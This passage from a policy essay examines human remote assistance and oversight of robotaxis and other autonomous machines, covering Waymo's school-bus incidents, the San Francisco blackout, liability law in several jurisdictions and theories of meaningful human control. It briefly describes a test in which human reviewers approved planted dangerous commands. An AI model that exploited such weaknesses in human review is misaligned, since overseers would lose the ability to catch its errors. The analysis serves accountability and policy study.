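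Zoox makes the strongest promise of the seven companies. Its letter says a robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote worker's information was out of date. No company can guarantee this, because the vehicle can check guidance only against what its own sensors and software detect. If they mistake a flashing light for a reflection and the remote worker makes the same mistake, the vehicle will find no conflict.

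Waymo has said little publicly about the case. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports only that the company appreciated the NTSB's work. Markey had asked each company about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo replied five weeks after the incident in Austin. It told him that its vehicles could reject advice, but withheld the incident details as confidential business information.

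Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks Waymo's wording hides what its remote staff do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that a vehicle can be "in charge" of driving while a person performs some of it. Reading traffic lights is part of driving, for example, so a remote agent who tells a vehicle the colour of a light is doing some of the driving. Waymo had described an agent's information as just one additional input, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer.

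The comparison with a pedal is a little unfair, because Waymo says its vehicles evaluate advice, which a car doesn't normally do with input from its accelerator. Koopman's point about reading signals is much stronger, because recognising a school bus and its flashing lights is part of driving, and in Austin the vehicle passed that task to a person.

Waymo can reply that its arrangement fits the definition of remote assistance in a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. The agent in Michigan was presumably an assistant by this definition. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme against the best practice in 2025, and Waymo says the audit confirmed that it complied. But an audit of procedures and training doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers or how often vehicles act on them.

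The two sides disagree partly about the word "driver", but agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle who decides. A Waymo chooses how to move and can refuse advice, but a remote person can supply the fact that determines whether it moves at all. In the terms used for the farm delivery, the agent's formal job was remote assistance, but if the Waymo was waiting for the answer, the agent was also approving its next move.

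Companies could test their claim by giving vehicles wrong answers in simulation or on a closed track. They would need separate results for different kinds of mistake, because a vehicle might reject every path that would hit a cyclist and still accept most wrong answers about buses.

They could also restrict what a remote agent's answer can do. An agent might be able to keep a vehicle stopped for a school bus but not release it until the vehicle's own cameras detected that the bus's lights were off and its stop arms had folded in. If a bus broke down with its lights on, a Waymo would be stuck behind it, and someone might have to drive out to move the Waymo. That seems acceptable near children, but applying the same restriction to every question would leave many more vehicles blocking traffic.

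### The incidents that continued

The Austin school district had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos before the NTSB became involved. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could be sure that its vehicles would obey the law. The decision was Waymo's to make, and it refused. Under Storr's patented registry, the district could have applied for an exclusion zone around each school, and a separate organisation would have ruled on the application.

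Waymo defended that choice by comparing its vehicles with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company is confident it performs better than people around school buses, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Peña says only that Waymo handles thousands of encounters a week across the country.

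On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the incidents under review. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of these incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The article doesn't include the number of incidents that involved a remote agent, so the case on East Oltorf Street could be one of several or an exception.

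Waymo told Reuters that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The absence of citations is encouraging, at least in Austin, where Koopman notes that buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them. It is weaker evidence about cities without such cameras, where a violation may go unrecorded unless someone sees it.

The NTSB's final report may settle what the agent saw and whether their answer made the vehicle move. When the board opened its investigation in January 2026, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the report in early 2027. Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

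### A blackout in San Francisco

Remote staff can endanger a child with a single wrong answer or block a city's streets by answering late. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

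Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the delays to the company's vehicles during a large power cut. The vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go on. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In the larger one, many vehicles sent requests at once, and some answers arrived so late that the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

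Waymo reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The software could therefore often cope, but Waymo doesn't say how many crossings needed a person's confirmation, how many vehicles got stuck, or how long they waited. It eventually suspended the service, told the vehicles to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

A backlog may not fully explain Waymo's traffic jams during the blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, so some vehicles may have been unable to reach anyone. Waymo doesn't mention this in its account. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the agents may instead have been able to reach the vehicles, but the vehicles rejected all their suggestions. He presents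 both explanations as speculation.

Smith is more critical of what the vehicles did while they waited. Engineers class a vehicle as "level 4" if it can drive itself within set conditions and reach a safe stop without human help. Smith says a system that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over. Two months after the blackout, Waymo told Markey that vehicles that lose contact with their remote staff can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. It hasn't explained why some vehicles in San Francisco stopped in the street instead.

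### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

Some assumed figures help to show how a queue like this forms. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Suppose all the vehicles are on the road, each asks one question an hour, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds:

3,000 questions × 30 seconds = 90,000 seconds = 25 hours of work

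The questions from each hour would keep 25 agents busy, so the other 45 would be free. The number of agents needed rises in proportion to the number of questions:

| Questions per vehicle per hour | Agents needed | What happens with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 45 are free |
| 2 | 50 | Agents are busy 71% of the time |
| 3 | 75 | The queue grows by 600 questions an hour |
| 6 | 150 | The queue grows by 9,600 questions an hour |

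If each vehicle asked two questions an hour, the agents would be just above the 70% workload limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite. At three, the vehicles would send 9,000 questions an hour and the agents could answer only 8,400. A vehicle would wait about four minutes for an answer after one hour at that rate and almost nine minutes after two, and the queue would keep growing as long as the rate held.

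In practice, the queue would level off, because a vehicle waiting for one answer is unlikely to send a request about the next junction. But this would help the agents only because more vehicles would be stopped, perhaps in the middle of the road.

The real figures were certainly different. Waymo's vehicles are spread over several cities, some are parked at any given time, and the software resolves many of its requests before an agent responds. But agents need certification for each kind of request, so not all 70 could have answered questions about dark traffic lights. Requests also arrive in bursts during a blackout, so a company that hires for an average hour will have far too few agents in one.

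Stuck vehicles can create more work. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If one can't move until the vehicle in front does, an agent who answers the rear one first wastes time. He suspects companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when they have more than they can handle, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. A system that treats each vehicle separately doesn't show agents the whole junction, which they may need to see to decide which vehicle to free first.

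Waymo's main remedy is to have its vehicles send fewer confirmation requests. It announced software that would give them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue more cheaply than hiring hundreds of people for a rare emergency. It also moves the decision from the agents, who judged one junction at a time, to the engineers, whose choice applies to the whole fleet. That may be safer if many of the confirmations were unnecessary, but if agents had been catching real mistakes, those mistakes will now go through. Waymo must have records of how often its agents answered "no" at a dark junction, and publishing them would help outsiders judge the change.

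In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman also says that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, cut the mobile network and block the roads at the same time. Robotaxis would then have to get out of the way of ambulances without remote help, and adding remote staff would make no difference.

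### Remote operators in the home

Remote staff may also help household robots with chores the robots can't yet do alone. 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot, NEO, in October 2025. Press reports at the time described a service in which a remote operator guides the robot through unfamiliar tasks. The company reportedly promised that operators would connect only with the owner's consent, that owners could put parts of the home off limits, and that software could blur people in the operator's view. An owner would find it hard to check what an operator could see.

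Consent is complicated in a home because the owner may agree to a session while a guest, a cleaner or a child is in the room. Blurring people in the video protects their privacy, but could also hide a toddler's fingers in a drawer the robot is about to close. Motional avoids part of this problem by giving its remote staff no access to the cameras or microphones inside its cars, but a household robot's operator has to see the room to do the job. An independent tester could try to start a session without the owner's approval, order the robot into a forbidden room, and compare the operator's video with what the robot's cameras recorded. The tester should also check whether the robot itself enforces the limits or relies on the company's server, because an intruder who took over the server could switch off any protection that depended on it.

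## Who answers for an approved command in law and ethics

If a household robot crushes a guest's fingers in a drawer while a remote operator is guiding it, the guest needs to know whom to claim against. The operator, the operator's employer, the robot's maker and its owner could all blame one another. Legislators have settled more of this question for driverless cars than for household robots, but they disagree about who should decide whether a command is suitable. German law requires a person to approve unusual manoeuvres, British law makes a licensed company responsible for oversight, and California regulates the training and licences of remote staff.

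### A person who approves manoeuvres in Germany

Section 1d of Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle as a natural person, which rules out a company or a program. This person can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it to carry out.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes how a supervisor approves an autonomous vehicle's manoeuvres. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor approves one, the vehicle checks it and must refuse to carry it out if it would endanger people.

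The supervisor approves a command by consenting to it, and the vehicle then runs its own check, which the supervisor can't override. Passengers, but not pedestrians, can also deactivate the autonomous driving at any time. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, because the vehicle must be able to drive without continuous monitoring and stop safely if its radio link fails. A separate ordinance has also permitted remote driving since 2025.

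Nobody knows yet how well the procedure works in ordinary service. The German vehicle authority told the research service in April 2026 that no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for this level of automation.

### A licensed operator in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes organisations responsible for self-driving vehicles. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel empty or with only passengers and freight, a licensed operator must also oversee it, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence.

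The British approach has a practical advantage, because the operator, rather than the employee who approves a manoeuvre, controls shift lengths, screen quality and the number of vehicles per person. The disadvantage is that a company may divide the work so finely that no one feels responsible for a particular approval. To address this, a licence condition could require the operator to record who approved each command.

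Much of this has not yet taken effect. The operator licensing section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* wasn't in force when the act became law, and some of the act's provisions still aren't.

### Drivers and assistants in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that cover both remote drivers and remote assistants. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, or alerts it that it should stop safely. Assistants need training and a valid driving licence. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years, with no negligence points on it. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle.

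Because the law says "part or all", it covers Koopman's objection that remote staff can do some of the driving. By his reasoning, the agent who answered the Waymo's question about the school bus would arguably count as a remote driver in California. But the agent also supplied information, as a remote assistant does. The definitions overlap, so a regulator or court will have to choose between them.

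The choice will soon matter more because California is tightening its rules for remote drivers. The DMV has confirmed that it accepts foreign licences, so remote staff may now work abroad. But Senate Bill 1246 will require companies to use remote drivers who are based in the United States and hold US licences, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it applies from 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

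The version that the State Senate passed would also have required remote assistants to be in the country and to hold California licences, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*. Both accounts of the signed law mention only drivers. If the law covers only drivers, Waymo could keep its assistants in the Philippines, and every company would have a reason to classify its staff as assistants.

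### Bills in Washington

Federal law could override some of these state rules. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House committee voted 12–11 on 10 February 2026 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal rules for automated vehicles and limit the authority of states and cities. Senator Markey published his report on remote staff seven weeks later.

In a statement accompanying the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he was working on a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, the latency of their connections, and reporting. In May, a House committee released a transport bill with the first comprehensive federal framework for driverless trucks, according to *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026). In November, Legal 500 was still discussing how California's law might shape future federal legislation.

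If Congress limited state authority before setting a federal standard for remote reviewers, companies might have no binding standard to meet. In July, the federal regulator's administrator said the agency was still creating performance requirements for automated vehicles (ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026)).

### Human oversight in European product law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

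"Authority" is the most useful word in that list. A reviewer who understands a system perfectly and has a button to stop it still lacks authority if she gets into trouble whenever she uses it.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review).

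Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to a robotaxi. The German briefing describes automated driving systems as high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 2 leaves most requirements for road vehicles and aircraft to the laws regulators use to approve them. Officials must take Article 14 into account when they write new rules under those laws. So a company that claims its remote reviewers comply with Article 14 hasn't shown that its cars meet any particular standard of supervision.

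The EU's Machinery Regulation is more specific about other mobile machines, such as a robot that weeds vegetable fields. From January 2027, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. That person may use the function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see, directly or indirectly, the area where it moves and works. The machine must not operate if the function isn't active.

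The regulation gives the supervisor of a weeding robot less power than a German technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre around an obstacle. It also sets a higher standard for the information the supervisor receives, which must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. A strict inspector might doubt that any single camera can meet that standard.

American military policy is much less specific about individual commands. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department treats "appropriate" as flexible, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. Senior officials must review covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this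 review for an urgent military need. A weapon that can't stay within its commander's intentions must stop its attack or get more input from an operator. People therefore make much of the decision months or years before an attack, and the directive includes little about what a reviewer at a screen should be able to see.

### A reviewer in Manila approves a manoeuvre

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a broken-down lorry on a two-way street. It proposes to cross a solid line and pass the lorry in the oncoming lane. A reviewer in Manila studies the picture for six seconds and approves. A cyclist hidden by the lorry rides out, and the car hits her and breaks her leg.

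In Germany, the cyclist could claim straight away from the insurer of the car's keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle. The keeper is liable even without being at fault, so the cyclist wouldn't have to prove what the reviewer saw. A failure of the automation isn't normally an excuse. Claims for injuries can reach €10 million, twice the usual limit.

She could also sue the reviewer, but that would be harder. German law presumes that a human driver who causes an injury was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this presumption doesn't apply to a technical supervisor, who is liable only for negligently or deliberately breaking a duty. Taking six seconds might be negligent if the reviewer could have asked for another camera angle, but reasonable if every view was blocked.

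The car's maker might be liable too. The car was supposed to check whether the manoeuvre endangered anyone and refuse it if so, so the injury is some evidence that the check failed. But the lorry may also have hidden the cyclist from the car's sensors, and the law can't have been meant to require a vehicle to detect what no sensor could.

Recovering money from the maker has been difficult because insurers have to prove a software fault without full access to the data. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims when the technology is very complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and in May 2026 Germany had only a ministry's draft.

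Under these rules, a program's maker can be liable without fault if the program approves the manoeuvre because of a defect, but if a person approves it, someone usually has to prove that the person was negligent. A maker might therefore benefit from having a person approve its software's manoeuvres, even if that person prevents few accidents. Germany protects the cyclist by making the keeper pay in either case, but the maker might still benefit when it and the insurer argue over who bears the cost.

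Britain has a similar arrangement. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) explains that insurers first pay the injured person under a 2018 act and then try to recover the money. The authorised self-driving entity will generally be liable, and the licensed operator sometimes will be.

In California, the cyclist would ordinarily have to prove negligence or a defective product. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, but if a contractor in Manila employed the reviewer, the robotaxi company might dispute that this rule applies to it. Most such claims probably settle. A settlement would pay the cyclist but may keep the cause of the accident secret.

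| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must oversee the car | A technical supervisor, who must be a person | A licensed operator | The permit holder, with trained remote staff |
| Who pays the cyclist | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The car's insurer, which can then recover the money | The company or its insurer, usually after proof of negligence or a defect |
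| Who holds the main evidence | The keeper | The companies, subject to official investigation | The company, subject to the DMV's demands |

### Who can question the reviewer

The courts of the place where the cyclist was riding can normally hear her claim against the company. But a California court can't ordinarily compel a reviewer who is a Philippine citizen in Manila to testify, so investigators would need the reviewer's cooperation or help from the Philippine authorities. A country can usually apply its criminal law to an injury on its own roads, but it still has to bring the accused before its courts.

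In a letter asking for a federal investigation, the Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) warned that reviewers abroad aren't subject to US jurisdiction and could make reckless decisions without facing the consequences. Carter is partly right about jurisdiction, but a reviewer in Manila can still lose a job, and the company that relies on the approval is still subject to American courts and regulators. The letter's example of a dangerous foreign driver is a lorry driver who crashed in California, and that crash isn't evidence about people who review pictures from overseas.

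Regulators can solve part of the problem by acting against the company's permit. California's DMV can now take action against a manufacturer that doesn't answer a request for information. It could also require every permit holder to make remote staff available for questioning, wherever they work. A company that couldn't produce its reviewer would then risk losing its permit to operate its fleet, which is probably a stronger incentive than a court order that staff in Manila don't have to obey.

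### What the log has to contain

If the reviewer is out of reach, investigators will depend on the log. German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about the trip, including the times when someone approved a manoeuvre. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that storing this data conflicts with data protection and that insurers' access to it is unclear, which may delay claims.

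When a police officer reports that a driverless car has broken a traffic law, California's DMV can demand video and data on speed, distance, braking and steering. The list doesn't include the picture on the remote assistant's screen or the assistant's answer. The DMV can ask for other information through a "Preliminary Information Notice", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), but it would first have to suspect that an assistant was involved.

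Investigators need the picture as the reviewer saw it, along with the time it appeared, the vehicle's proposal, the reviewer's answer, the connection delay and the version of the rules in use. The car's own camera recording can't replace that picture, because it may clearly show a cyclist's front wheel where the compressed image sent to the reviewer in Manila showed a grey smudge. A jury that watched only the sharper recording would probably judge the reviewer too harshly.

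The AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but in Germany the cyclist generally has about three years to bring a claim. A company that deleted its records after seven months could have destroyed the best evidence before she found a lawyer. Keeping a copy in the country where the car drives until claims expire would solve this problem as well as the problem of a server abroad.

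### Control without pressing a button

A court can order compensation without deciding whether anyone was in control of the car. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a robotaxi that passes a lorry when the lane is clear should also wait when a cyclist may be coming.

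The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

By this standard, the click in Manila isn't enough for control. If the reviewer was never trained on the car's blind spots, they wouldn't meet the tracing condition, and investigators would have to look for someone else, such as the manager who wrote the training. The safety manager at the farm can have control without clicking anything. She never sees a landing, but her wind limit makes the drone respond to a reason she cares about, and she can explain why she chose that limit.

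The best reply is that people's reasons conflict. The passenger wants to catch a train, the company wants its car out of the lane, and the cyclist wants the car to wait. A car that always obeyed the company would track somebody's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only the relevant moral reasons count, but deciding which reasons are relevant is as hard as deciding what makes a command "suitable".

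Their account is more useful as a test than as a definition. An engineer could change one important fact in a simulation, such as adding the cyclist's wheel at the edge of the lorry, and check whether the car and reviewer together make a different decision. If they don't, the system fails the tracking condition, regardless of what anyone thinks about the passenger's train.

### Blame for the nearest person

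The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She examines the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the machines had made those mistakes more likely.

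A remote reviewer is easy to blame for an approved command because the log contains the reviewer's name beside the word "approved", but probably not the names of the people who chose the camera, the question put to the reviewer or the number of vehicles assigned to each person. A company can also replace a reviewer in a week, while redesigning the system may take a year.

The best reply to Elish is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Safety investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Someone who thinks she deserved punishment can still find it strange that nobody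 else was charged.

Under Elish's argument, careless operators can still be blamed, but an investigation shouldn't end with them. If a company dismisses a reviewer but keeps the same review screen, the next reviewer will probably make similar mistakes.

### When a reviewer can fairly take the blame

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an effective overseer needs four things:

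- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to the relevant facts
- self-control
- intentions that fit the role

They also argue that an overseer who has the first three is morally responsible, so a company that fails to provide them can't fairly blame its overseer for the result.

In Manila, the reviewer had the power to refuse the manoeuvre, but it is doubtful that they had access to the facts, because the lorry hid the cyclist. They might have lacked self-control after eleven hours of a twelve-hour shift. If the company pays a bonus for quick answers, the reviewer's intentions may also be a problem, since the bonus gives them a reason to put clearing the lane ahead of looking for cyclists. Each gap needs its own remedy, because training won't help a reviewer see past a lorry and another camera won't help one who is falling asleep.

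Anthropic's test with planted commands fits the scheme less well. Most testers approved the dangerous command, although they could see its text and could refuse it.

The main objection is that "enough" and "suitable" have no threshold. A company could use the list to argue that its pictures are suitable because a reviewer can usually see most of the road, and an injured cyclist could use the same list to argue that they aren't. Sterz and colleagues' conditions also describe what makes good oversight possible, whereas a regulator needs to know whether it happens. The list should therefore come with a measure of how often reviewers catch planted hazards. If they catch 30%, the company hasn't reduced the risk much, however well it scores on the four conditions.

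### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that requiring human oversight helps at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on abilities people mostly don't have. He argues that such policies can do harm because they give officials a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and then shift responsibility to the employees who work with them.

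Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

For the robotaxi, this would mean that a company couldn't get a permit just by promising that a person will check a car that sometimes misjudges school buses. Before the car carried passengers, the company would have to show how often the person corrects the car's decisions and how often the person makes them worse. No company gave Senator Markey figures like these.

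The best reply to Green is that a weak check can still prevent some accidents, and removing the duty might remove the check. JPL's rover drivers noticed sand ripples that Claude couldn't have known about, and changed the route. Green's examples also come from government decisions about people, where an official may have no clear way to tell whether the algorithm is wrong. A robot can often stop and wait while someone looks, and a sand ripple is easier to recognise than a wrong prediction about a defendant.

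These points defend good review, which Green doesn't oppose. His criticism is strongest against a rule that only requires a human "in the loop", because a company can meet it by hiring someone and giving them a button. The German procedure is least open to this criticism, because it keeps the car stopped until the supervisor approves and makes the keeper pay if the approval was wrong. But even the German procedure doesn't require anyone to show how often supervisors are right.

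### Who writes the rules, and who can read them

Most of these arguments concern the person who approves a command, but the rules behind the approval affect many more people. Public bodies usually write the broad rules. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a British minister must consult vehicle businesses, road users and road-safety groups about the principles for judging self-driving cars, and both Houses of Parliament must approve those principles. California's DMV took 20 months to go from first draft to final rules, with a workshop, a hearing and two revisions.

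Companies write the detailed rules, such as when a car should send a person a question about a school bus and what answers the person can choose. Nobody has to consult road users about these rules, and some companies wouldn't show them to Senator Markey. Companies have a fair argument for some secrecy, since a vandal who knew exactly what makes a car stop could block a street, but that doesn't justify hiding the wording of a question about a school bus.

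British law provides for a public register of the company responsible for each authorised vehicle. The injured cyclist could use it to find out whom to contact, but not which rule had allowed the car to cross the line.

Challenging a rule or a decision is even harder. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break the law can leave a "notice of noncompliance" with the car's documents. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the regulator depends on the accused company to deliver the complaint. The rules specify no penalty. Covington gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date for these notices, while the California State Assembly gives 1 January.

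California's DMV now has better tools for correcting a company. Under its old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. When the robotaxi company Cruise caused a series of disruptions in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut to Cruise's fleet. The new rules let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). An official is more likely to impose limits like these than a penalty that closes a business.

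Emergency workers in California, such as fire officers, can now also tell manufacturers to keep their vehicles out of an area temporarily, and can expect them to comply. Companies must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. By comparison, Waymo left a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes during one call in San Francisco's blackout.

### The case for a public registry

That fire officer may still have to contact several companies during a fire. A public registry could send the zone to all of them at once, as in Storr's design. The registry could also publish each rule with its author, date, reasons and earlier versions. A resident could enter a sample command, such as landing a drone in the yard next door at midnight, and find out whether the rules allow it and why.

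A common source also prevents mismatches like the one between DJI's map and the FAA's, but those mismatches can reveal errors. If everyone uses one registry and an employee mistakenly lists a hospital's landing pad as closed, every air ambulance drone in the country gets the same wrong information.

Concentrated control is a greater danger than a wrong entry. In February 2026, Markey warned that a hostile takeover of an overseas control centre could give attackers "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The warning overstates what an intruder could do at companies whose cars don't accept steering commands from outside. It would be much more accurate for a registry with Storr's power to seize robots and send them new orders.

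The body in charge could also misuse its power. The FAA withdrew its ban on drones near unmarked official cars after a photojournalist challenged it in court. If the agency had also run the only server that approves flights, pilots might have received only unexplained refusals, which are harder to contest in court.

A public registry could provide much of its benefit by publishing rules, without also issuing commands, which create much of the danger. It would need no connection to any robot's motors. Operators would download the rules and apply them on their own servers, as LAANC's twelve suppliers do with the FAA's map, and the robots would keep their on-board checks. An independent tribunal could hear challenges. An emergency zone would expire after a few hours unless someone renewed it and gave a reason.

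This arrangement has drawbacks. An operator could ignore a published rule, so inspectors would have to compare its logs with the registry and fine it for violations. A robot that lost contact would be using an old copy of the registry. Some rules also can't be public, such as a zone around a women's refuge whose address must stay secret. The registry could send that zone only to approved operators, mixed with other zones so that it didn't stand out, but every recipient would make a leak more likely.

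A right to correct the rules also needs a deadline. If a neighbour wrongly lists Craig's farmyard as closed to drones and a tribunal takes six weeks to remove the entry, the correction comes too late to help a sick calf. Craig would need a quick provisional decision from someone other than the official who accepted the entry, and the neighbour would need a chance to object before that decision became permanent.
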